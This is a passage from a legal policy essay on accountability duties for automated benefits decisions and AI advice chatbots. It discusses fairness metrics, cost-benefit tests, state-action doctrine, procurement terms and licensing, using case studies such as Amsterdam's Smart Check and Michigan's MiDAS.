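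A field trial in an American child-protection agency was more encouraging. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave teams of social workers access to a risk score for some of 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. The teams could ignore the score, and did not follow it mechanically. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills estimate that these teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The workers seem to have used the score to prompt a closer look at what had changed in a family. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) similarly found from transcripts that caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded middling ones.

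The difference probably lies in the task. The child-protection teams had about five members, discussed each case, and knew things the algorithm did not. The caseworkers in Los Angeles saw a finished answer and had nothing to test it against. Someone reviewing a benefits decision is more like those caseworkers, unless the claimant can supply new facts. That is a good reason to let her speak to the reviewer. An agency could slip cases with known errors into reviewers' work and count how many they catch. This would be much better evidence that review works than a policy stating that a human makes the final decision.

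Human review can also be unequal. Some systems send a case to a person only when the model is uncertain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, point out that models tend to be less certain about groups they have little data on, so members of those groups would wait longer and face more variable decisions. They think this could be unlawful discrimination in Britain. They prefer to show the reviewer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. They admit that nobody knows whether this improves decisions.

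### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried unusually hard to build a fair system for choosing which welfare applications officials should investigate more closely. The city left nationality, gender and age out of the model, called Smart Check, and had outside experts examine it. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which opposed the project. In June 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an account based on the city's data.

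The first version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, even though it had no information about nationality. The city corrected this by giving some past cases more weight in training. In 2023 it ran the new version on about 1,600 real applications. That version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding problems. Amsterdam ended the trial late that year, after spending roughly €500,000.

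The reversal suggests that a correction that works on old records may fail on new applicants, although in a pilot this small it may have been due to chance. The tests worked, since the city, unlike the Dutch tax authority, stopped before it relied on the model. But a smaller city could not easily afford such tests, and ending the trial left the decisions to caseworkers, who may also be biased.

### Why fairness measures conflict

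Amsterdam also had to decide what counted as fair. Suppose a tool looks for fraud in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups it catches half of the fraud, and half of the people it flags are guilty. The groups differ only in how much fraud there is:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who committed fraud | 100 | 200 |
| Guilty people flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Innocent people flagged | 50 | 100 |
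| All innocent people | 900 | 800 |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 5.6% | 12.5% |

An official would see the tool as equally reliable for both groups. An innocent person in group B would be more than twice as likely to face an investigation. Both descriptions are correct. If *p* is the rate of fraud, *c* the share of fraud the tool catches and *v* the share of flags that are right, then:

share of innocent people flagged = *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

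When *c* and *v* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* always has more wrongly flagged people, unless every flag is right or the tool catches no one. To bring the share of innocent people flagged in group B down to 5.6%, the tool could flag only about 44 of them. If it still caught 100 guilty people, 69% of its flags in group B would be right, against 50% in group A. If only half of its flags in group B were right, it would catch about 44 of the 200 guilty people, or 22%.

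This explains much of the dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica found that the program had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races.

A duty of equal treatment therefore has to specify how equality is measured, or companies will pick the measure that makes their product look best. For fraud detection, the share of innocent people flagged seems the best choice, because they are the people an accusation harms most. But the only simple way to equalise that share across races may be to set a different threshold for each, which American courts might well treat as intentional discrimination. Agencies also rarely know the true rate of fraud, since they find more of it where they look harder. It may be more useful to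 make a wrong flag less harmful, for example by continuing to pay people until a caseworker has spoken to them.

### What a better notice is worth

The *Mathews* test is easier to apply with figures. The following are illustrative and do not come from a real programme.

A hypothetical state ends 100,000 people's benefits in a year, and 8% of these decisions are wrong. Each of the 8,000 errors costs the person affected $1,500, a total of $12 million. Clearer notices would lead more people to appeal and halve the errors, saving $6 million. The notices would cost $2 each, or $200,000, and lead to 10,000 appeals at $150 each, or $1.5 million. The state would therefore spend $1.7 million to prevent $6 million of harm.

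Each percentage point of error means 1,000 wrong decisions. The notices would prevent 500 of them, a benefit worth $750,000. Dividing $1.7 million by $750,000 shows that the safeguard is worth its cost when more than about 2.3% of terminations are wrong.

If 4,000 of the appeals succeed and 6,000 fail, the state may have kept paying the 6,000 people who lost while they waited, which was Justice Black's objection in *Goldberg*. At $500 each, that adds $3 million and raises the break-even point to about 6.3%. The notices would still be worthwhile at 8%, but not by much. This also assumes that the notices halve the errors. Without the extra payments, they would have to prevent at least 14% of the errors to cover their cost.

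Real error rates are often well above these thresholds. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite estimates that 44% of food-aid denials and 20–40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation system are incorrect. The food-aid figure probably includes procedural faults, such as an unclear letter to someone who was ineligible, so the share of denials that wrongly withheld aid is probably lower. At error rates close to that of Michigan's automatic fraud findings, almost any effective safeguard would pay for itself.

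### The same test for a free chatbot

Now suppose people ask a free chatbot a million questions about benefits in a year, and 5% of the answers are wrong. Most of the 50,000 errors do no harm, because the person checks or the mistake doesn't matter, but one in 20 costs someone $1,500. The total loss is $3.75 million. (These figures are illustrative too.)

A correction channel would let users and agencies report wrong answers. Staff would check each report against the official rules, correct the answer for everyone, and alert people who had recently asked the same question. If the channel cost $500,000 a year, it would break even by preventing about 13% of the losses. That seems achievable, since one report about an appeal deadline could protect everyone who later asks about it.

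A hearing is much harder to justify. If 20,000 users disputed an answer and each hearing cost $150, the company would spend $3 million, and the hearings would have to prevent 80% of the losses to justify that expense. They could not, because most people, like the woman who missed her deadline, would discover the mistake only after the loss. The company also pays users no benefit that it could continue until a hearing. A short pause before closing an account would more often be justified, because the company makes that decision itself and can reverse it.

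The error rate could easily be higher than 5%. Gosciak and colleagues also tested a real advice chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers. It got 85% of their difficult multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% of a sample asked in open form. That is still far better than caseworkers did alone. If an expensive duty led companies to block questions about benefits, many people would probably get worse advice or none, which is what the justices feared in *Richmond*. A correction channel seems unlikely to have this effect because it is cheap.

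### Which company should do what?

An AI system often involves several organisations. Suppose a state hires a contractor to process Medicaid applications, and the contractor builds its system on an OpenAI model. OpenAI does not have the applicants' files and can't say why the state refused one of them. The state has the files but can't retrain the model. The duties would divide roughly like this:

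| Duty | Model developer | Deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Document known weaknesses; give the deployer access to the model's working | Tell the person which facts and rules decided her case |
| Hearing | Answer technical questions; let a court's expert test the system in confidence | Notify her, hear her, and keep payments going where the law requires it |
| Equal treatment | Test the general model for hidden effects of race, sex, religion and disability | Test the whole system on its own applicants, with a stated measure |
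| Correction | Fix faults that affect many customers, and warn before changing a model | Correct the person's record and reopen similar cases |

The deployer needs its own tests because a good model may not improve work in practice. Magesh and colleagues built a tool that drafted questions for Colorado's unemployment examiners to send to claimants and employers. The examiners liked it, and its questions were better than those in past files, so a vendor that relied on those two measures would have reported a success. But when the researchers randomly assigned examiners to work with or without the tool, it improved neither the quality nor the speed of their work.

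The intermediate contractor should take on the deployer's duties for whatever it controls, such as notice templates. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) recommends that providers and public bodies record who justifies an assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. Such records cost little and would have helped in the MiDAS case, where the agency and FAST disagreed years later about who had worded the letters.

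If harm happens anyway, a court has to divide the blame. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine what a system was built to pursue, what it could predict and what safety measures it had, and then trace each feature to the developer, the company that adapted the system, the deployer or the user. That may work well in a large lawsuit, but it is no use to someone who has lost $300 of food aid. That person should be able to complain to the agency that made the decision, without having to work out which company was at fault. The agency can then recover the cost from its suppliers.

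OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so it would carry both sets of duties as far as they fit. Instead of giving a legal reason, it could link each answer about a benefit to the official page it relied on and give that page's date. A legal-aid charity that built its own adviser on the same model would be the deployer, but it could hardly afford to run trials like Amsterdam's. An organisation of that size could more realistically rely on the developer's tests, check a few hundred typical questions and give users a telephone number for reporting mistakes.

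## What are the arguments for and against imposing the duties?

Even where a safeguard is worth having, people disagree about whether companies or only the government should have to provide it. Supporters of duties on companies mostly fear that governments will hand companies power without the limits that normally apply to it. Opponents fear that the duties will eliminate cheap help, and add that nobody has to use a chatbot.

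### Power that governments delegate

Metzger (2003) argues in *Privatization as Delegation* that the Constitution limits government power no matter who uses it, and that control over access to benefits is government power. She concludes that if a state lets a company decide who gets a benefit, a person who loses it should still be able to enforce those limits in court.

She thinks state action doctrine "arguably gets matters exactly backwards". Courts look for government involvement in the particular decision. People therefore have the most protection when officials supervise a company closely, even though they could often challenge those officials directly, and the least when the company decides alone. The doctrine also gives states a reason to supervise companies less. In the MiDAS case, the judge relied partly on how closely CSG and SAS had to work with state staff. A vendor's lawyer who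 read that ruling might advise less contact with the agency, which would be bad for claimants.

Metzger would have courts ask whether a company acts on the government's behalf, particularly in dealing with other people. If it does, the government must give those people an adequate way to enforce constitutional limits, but the company itself does not become a state actor. The government could let people complain to officials who review the company's decisions, or hire several providers so that none has a monopoly. If the government provides nothing adequate, a court should generally strike down the arrangement.

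The West Virginia vendor with the secret Medicaid formula would probably fail this test, because an official reviewing a complaint could not tell which factors the formula used. Medicare Advantage's outside review would probably pass, but a court would have to decide whether a good procedure is adequate when hardly anyone uses it.

The main legal reply is that existing doctrine gives courts little basis for imposing these duties. *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* argues that no existing doctrine categorically bars governments from delegating power to private parties, and that some doctrines exempt such delegations from constitutional requirements. Metzger accepted that her approach was less likely to succeed in court because it was new. Sixteen years after she proposed it, the Supreme Court still used the old tests in *Halleck*.

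Volokh (2026) raises a difficulty for critics who rely on bad results. If a study shows that a contractor made welfare worse, a state could choose a better contractor or write a better contract. This objection mostly does not apply to Metzger's argument, which does not depend on how well the contractor performs. A vendor that decided 99% of claims correctly would still have power over the people who made the other 1%, and they would need some way to challenge it.

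### Contracts and code

Freeman, another law professor, is more hopeful about outsourcing. *The Contracting State* (Freeman, 2001) predicted growing pressure for government contracts to include public-law norms of fairness, rationality and accountability. *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (Freeman, 2006) describes "publicization", in which companies commit themselves to public goals in exchange for lucrative government work. An AI vendor that built a system for one state to log the reasons for each decision could sell it to other states, and perhaps to private insurers.

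Governments have not always bargained this hard. *Outsourced & Automated*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center's study of state AI contracts (Fergusson 2023), found that agencies buy AI through the same process they use for elevators and printers. Vendors routinely use trade-secret law and contract terms to withhold information that agencies need to correct errors. So although a contract can bind a company to public norms, it can just as easily bring the company's secrecy into government. Freeman is right about what a determined buyer could obtain, but Michigan used its tender to request software that could decide cases without staff.

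American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it. Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* that programmers often change a rule as they translate it into code, and so make new policy that the public never sees. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised, and the state took two years to fix it. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

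Citron also thinks the *Mathews* test handles such errors badly, because finding one has a high fixed cost while the benefit builds up over many cases. Suppose an expert would charge $60,000 to find a faulty rule that costs each person it affects $1,500. The fee far exceeds the amount at stake in any one appeal, but if the rule has affected 1,000 people, they have lost $1.5 million in total. A hearing officer who takes one appeal at a time could still refuse the expert every time. Citron would therefore partly replace the contest between claimant and agency with a system of quality control that looks for such faults directly.

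One answer is that caseworkers distort rules too, and less visibly. Colorado's release notes recorded the faulty rules as programmers corrected them, whereas nobody records the rules that hundreds of caseworkers misremember. This is a good reason not to go back to paper, but it also strengthens the case for publishing and testing the code. Calo and Citron (2021) similarly argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that automation can undermine the expertise that justifies giving agencies power, but they would let agencies adopt tools that enhance it.

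### Private power over essential services

Metzger, Freeman and Citron all start from something the government does or pays for, whereas Rahman (2018), in *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, starts from the service itself. He would regulate goods according to their scale, how necessary they are and how vulnerable people are to whoever controls them. His remedies are regulatory oversight, "firewalls" and public options. A firewall might, for example, stop a company that sells insurance from using its benefits adviser to find customers.

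A state's only system for deciding Medicaid claims easily meets all three conditions. A general chatbot has the scale, but is harder to call necessary while people can still get help elsewhere. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some AI systems as "de facto centers of power" alongside people, states and enterprises. It does not propose legal personhood for AI, but its framing is still of little use to a claimant, who needs to know which company or agency must answer her.

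In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) propose that when companies score people, regulators should be able to test the scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and individuals should have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a wrong score. Both safeguards would apply whether or not the company works for the state.

### Human decisions may be worse

One argument against the duties is that, if they applied only to software, they could keep a worse human system in place. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, ask whether people or software would do the job better, whereas critics of automated decisions sometimes compare them with an ideal official. Their shorter essay in The Regulatory Review, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), points out that officials get tired, forget things and have biases, and that their reasoning is also hard to inspect.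 Delay hurts people as well. In early 2022 the US tax authority had a backlog of as many as 35 million returns and wanted to hire up to 10,000 people to work through it.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that software's decisions differ from people's in kind, not just in quality. Software gives more weight to whatever is easy to count, so automating a decision can change what the decision is about. They also doubt that adding a human reviewer solves the problem.

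Part of this argument is out of date, because current language models can read a doctor's letter or a claimant's own account of her illness. Whether the rest holds depends on the task. Adding up someone's income requires no moral judgement, and software should usually do it better than a person. Deciding how much care a disabled woman needs involves a judgement about what she should be able to do with her day, and an accurate prediction of what similar people received does not settle that.

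Coglianese and Lai's argument counts against demanding perfection from such software, but it also supports a duty to test it. They would use the software only where an agency has clear goals and current data, and they want agencies to check that it improves on the existing process. An agency cannot check this if the vendor hides the results.

### Help for people who have none

The access-to-justice objection is that duties could take help away from people who cannot afford a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which Congress created to fund free legal aid, reports that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. Its offices turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask. LSC's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), which drew on a survey of about 5,000 adults, found that 46% of those who had not sought help for a problem gave cost as a reason.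 LSC uses such figures to ask Congress for money, but even if they were much too high, many people would still be going without help.

LSC published that survey before ChatGPT came out, and people without lawyers now use AI a lot. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in over 18% of the documents such people file in court. The software makes mistakes, so the true share is uncertain. The filings also do not show that the AI's help was good, and Nippon says that Dela Torre's filings caused it a lot of pointless work.

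The size of the risk depends on how companies respond. The illustrative chatbot answers a million benefits questions a year, gets 5% wrong and causes an average loss of $75 per wrong answer. If a new duty cut the error rate to 3%, but the company also blocked a tenth of the questions to be safe, wrong answers would fall from 50,000 to 27,000, cutting losses by about $1.7 million. Right answers would fall from 950,000 to 873,000. If the people whose questions were blocked got no answer elsewhere, the duty would do more harm than good once a right answer was worth more than about $22 on average. That threshold is low, because right answers would be worth $30 on average if one in ten secured someone $300 of benefits.

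*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) rejects this sort of calculation, arguing that vulnerable people "should not be induced to give up basic human rights" even if some utilitarian projection shows they would be better off. This reply is strong when a company or agency offers someone a quick automated decision on condition that she give up a hearing. It is much weaker for advice, because someone who asks a chatbot about food aid gives up no right by asking. The calculation is therefore mainly an argument against heavy duties on independent providers, and gives little reason to oppose duties on software that decides claims.

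### Small companies and evasive agencies

Large companies can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones. If testing and paperwork cost $400,000 a year, that is 0.004% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $2 million. Differences between states add to the cost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures and describes "a complex and increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". Heavy duties could leave the market to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, weakening the competition that lets users switch providers.

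An exemption for small companies would be a poor solution, because a company with a dozen employees could process every benefits claim in a state. It would be better to scale the duties to how many people a system affects and how badly it could hurt them. A regulator could also publish a shared set of test questions, which would save each small company from writing its own.

Another objection is that duties on vendors may help agencies escape responsibility. If a claimant can sue the software company, officials have an excuse to send her there. Michigan's officials tried to blame the computer even without such a duty on the vendor. Metzger's approach avoids the problem by leaving the duty with the government. The objection is a good reason to add vendors' duties to the agency's own and never to replace the agency's duties with them.

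### Is there anywhere else to go?

One argument against the duties is that people can stop using a private service, which they cannot do with the state. Metzger accepts a version of this argument because she counts a choice of providers as one way to hold delegated power to account. Another argument is that bad advice from a chatbot doesn't change a person's legal rights. The agency must still consider her claim and give her a hearing before it stops her benefit. But many rights have deadlines, so she can lose one while she relies on a wrong answer.

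Leaving also helps only if she has a better alternative, and a rival chatbot may make the same mistake. The agency's staff have her file, and the agency can sometimes make up for their bad advice, as it could for Ms. Jones. If an agency replaces its advisers with a private chatbot, people lose that legal protection as well as the chance to talk to an adviser.

Some governments have cut staff after automating. Citron cites reports that Florida's benefits department reduced its workforce by 43%, and that Texas expected to cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years, though Texas ended its main contract early in 2007 and delayed the system. Years later, Florida's Medicaid phone line was blocking more than half of all calls, but the earlier cuts may have had little to do with that. Both states were automating their own offices, so their experience does not show that a government would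 close an advice service because people can ask ChatGPT, but it makes that easier to believe.

People could lose access to human advisers without anyone intending it. Imagine a county with 20 benefits advisers who answer 40,000 enquiries a year. A free chatbot starts answering 30,000 of them, so the county keeps only five advisers. Each still handles 2,000 enquiries, but most are now difficult, and waiting times rise. More people give up and use the chatbot, enquiries to advisers fall again, and the county cuts more advisers. Eventually the people who most need an adviser can't reach one. Scott (2026) notes in *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net* that digital access requires a working phone, internet, data, the right language, digital skills and time.

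At that point the argument that users can leave has failed, and constitutional law offers them very little protection. Metzger explains that a government that withdraws completely from a service raises few constitutional concerns, because the Constitution rarely requires it to provide any service. A county that closed its advice office and left people to find ChatGPT would have withdrawn from the service rather than delegated it, even though its residents would be in much the same position as if the county had hired a company to run the service.

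Legislators could impose more duties on a chatbot company once the public service had shrunk, but OpenAI does not set county budgets and could hardly track staffing in thousands of counties. It seems fairer to start with the county, which could be required to show, before cutting staff, that people can still get an answer from a person in time to act on it. If people have 60 days to appeal, the useful measure might be the share of callers who reach an adviser within a week. If the county instead sent people to a particular company under an agreement, that company would have less reason to object to further duties, because it would have chosen to take the office's place.

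Families have somewhat better protection in education. If a district closed its nearest campus because so many pupils had left for an AI-run charter school, the state would still have to provide schooling somewhere, though it might be an hour away by bus.

### Five instruments

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast it works | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-actor status | Some contractors and funded providers | Slowly; the MiDAS suit took years and never reached trial | The injured person, in court | Uncertain rulings; independent providers escape |
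| Sector statute | Whichever companies the legislature names | About a year for British care homes; nearly three for Colorado's AI law | A regulator, and individuals if the statute lets them sue | Exemptions, weak enforcement, federal override |
| Procurement terms | Vendors and funded providers that sign | From the next contract or renewal | The agency | The agency ignores breaches or never asks for the terms |
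| Licensing or fiduciary duty | Companies that give legal or benefits advice | Quickly where a regulator already has the power, as in England | The licensing body, or clients who sue | Bans useful help, or shields lawyers from competition |
| Public option | The government | Over one or more budget years | Legislators; courts only if a statute creates a right | Too little money |

The best argument for treating AI providers as state actors is that it does not require legislators to act. Metzger warns that governments may be unwilling to pay for safeguards when a programme serves "politically impotent groups", and many people on benefits fit that description. But a ruling like the one Crawford and Schultz want would come only after someone had been harmed and found a lawyer.

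Of the five, only a statute could cover all three kinds of provider, but a statute is easy to undo. The House draft would block some state AI laws and in return require large developers to address "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That exchange would not help a family that lost Medicaid because of faulty software.

A statute could also protect employees who report faults. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal proposes whistleblower protection, codes of conduct and impact statements because she thinks legislators have been too slow to regulate AI directly. A company can drop its own code of conduct whenever it likes. Whistleblower protection is more promising because employees can see what trade secrecy hides from claimants. Someone at PricewaterhouseCoopers, for example, could have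 revealed the firm's critical report on Robodebt.

Procurement terms can reach many people without new legislation. Fergusson lists nine states that use uFACTS, Deloitte's system for unemployment claims, so Deloitte would find it hard to refuse a clause that they all adopted together. Metzger mentions proposals to make claimants third-party beneficiaries, who could sue to enforce the vendor's promises even though they did not sign the contract.

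A guaranteed public option would protect people from bad private services by giving them an alternative. LSC asked Congress for $2.1 billion for 2027, which it estimates would be enough to serve the nearly two million eligible applicants its offices now turn away. People over the income limit, which was $19,950 for a single person in 2026, would still be excluded. A public chatbot would cost less per question, but New York's MyCity shows that a publicly owned chatbot can still give wrong answers. Legislators would also need to give people a remedy for wrong official advice, as Congress did for Ms. Jones, or many would go uncompensated under *Richmond*.

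### Licensing AI that gives advice

Licensed lawyers must meet standards of competence and confidentiality, but American law mostly addresses only whether an AI company is practising without a licence. Kalish explains that an Illinois statute from the mid-1800s bars unlicensed people from practising law, and another from 1917 bans corporations from providing legal services. He thinks the 1917 statute is the obvious fit for OpenAI, but Nippon sued under the older one. A ruling for OpenAI might therefore leave open whether the newer statute covers chatbots.

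Neither statute offers OpenAI a way to qualify. A legislature could instead require a professional to check the advice. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) describes a proposal for mental health under which a licensed professional would have to validate AI-generated advice. That may suit a patient in crisis, but it would be a bad rule for ordinary questions about benefits, because users would have to wait for answers and the checking would be expensive. If a professional spent five minutes on each of a million answers, the work would take about 83,000 hours. At $60 an hour, it would cost $5 million, more than the $3.75 million that all the wrong answers cost people in the earlier illustration.

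England's approach with Garfield is more practical because the regulator licensed the service as a whole. A similar licence for benefits advice could require a company to pass regular tests on deadlines and eligibility, carry insurance and refer difficult cases to a person. Companies that provide only general information could be exempt, though the line would be hard to draw when a user uploads her own letter and asks what to do. Lawyers should not control the licensing body alone, since they compete with the services it would license.

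A fiduciary duty addresses a different problem, disloyalty, by requiring an adviser to put the client's interests first, as a lawyer or trustee must. Suppose a benefits chatbot is free because a Medicare Advantage insurer pays its provider for each new member. The chatbot could steer people away from a plan that would suit them better without saying anything false. A fiduciary duty would forbid that arrangement, at least unless users knew about the payments and properly agreed to them. It would do less for the woman who missed her deadline, because the company in her case had no conflict of interest. She would need a duty of care and a way to claim small losses without hiring a lawyer.
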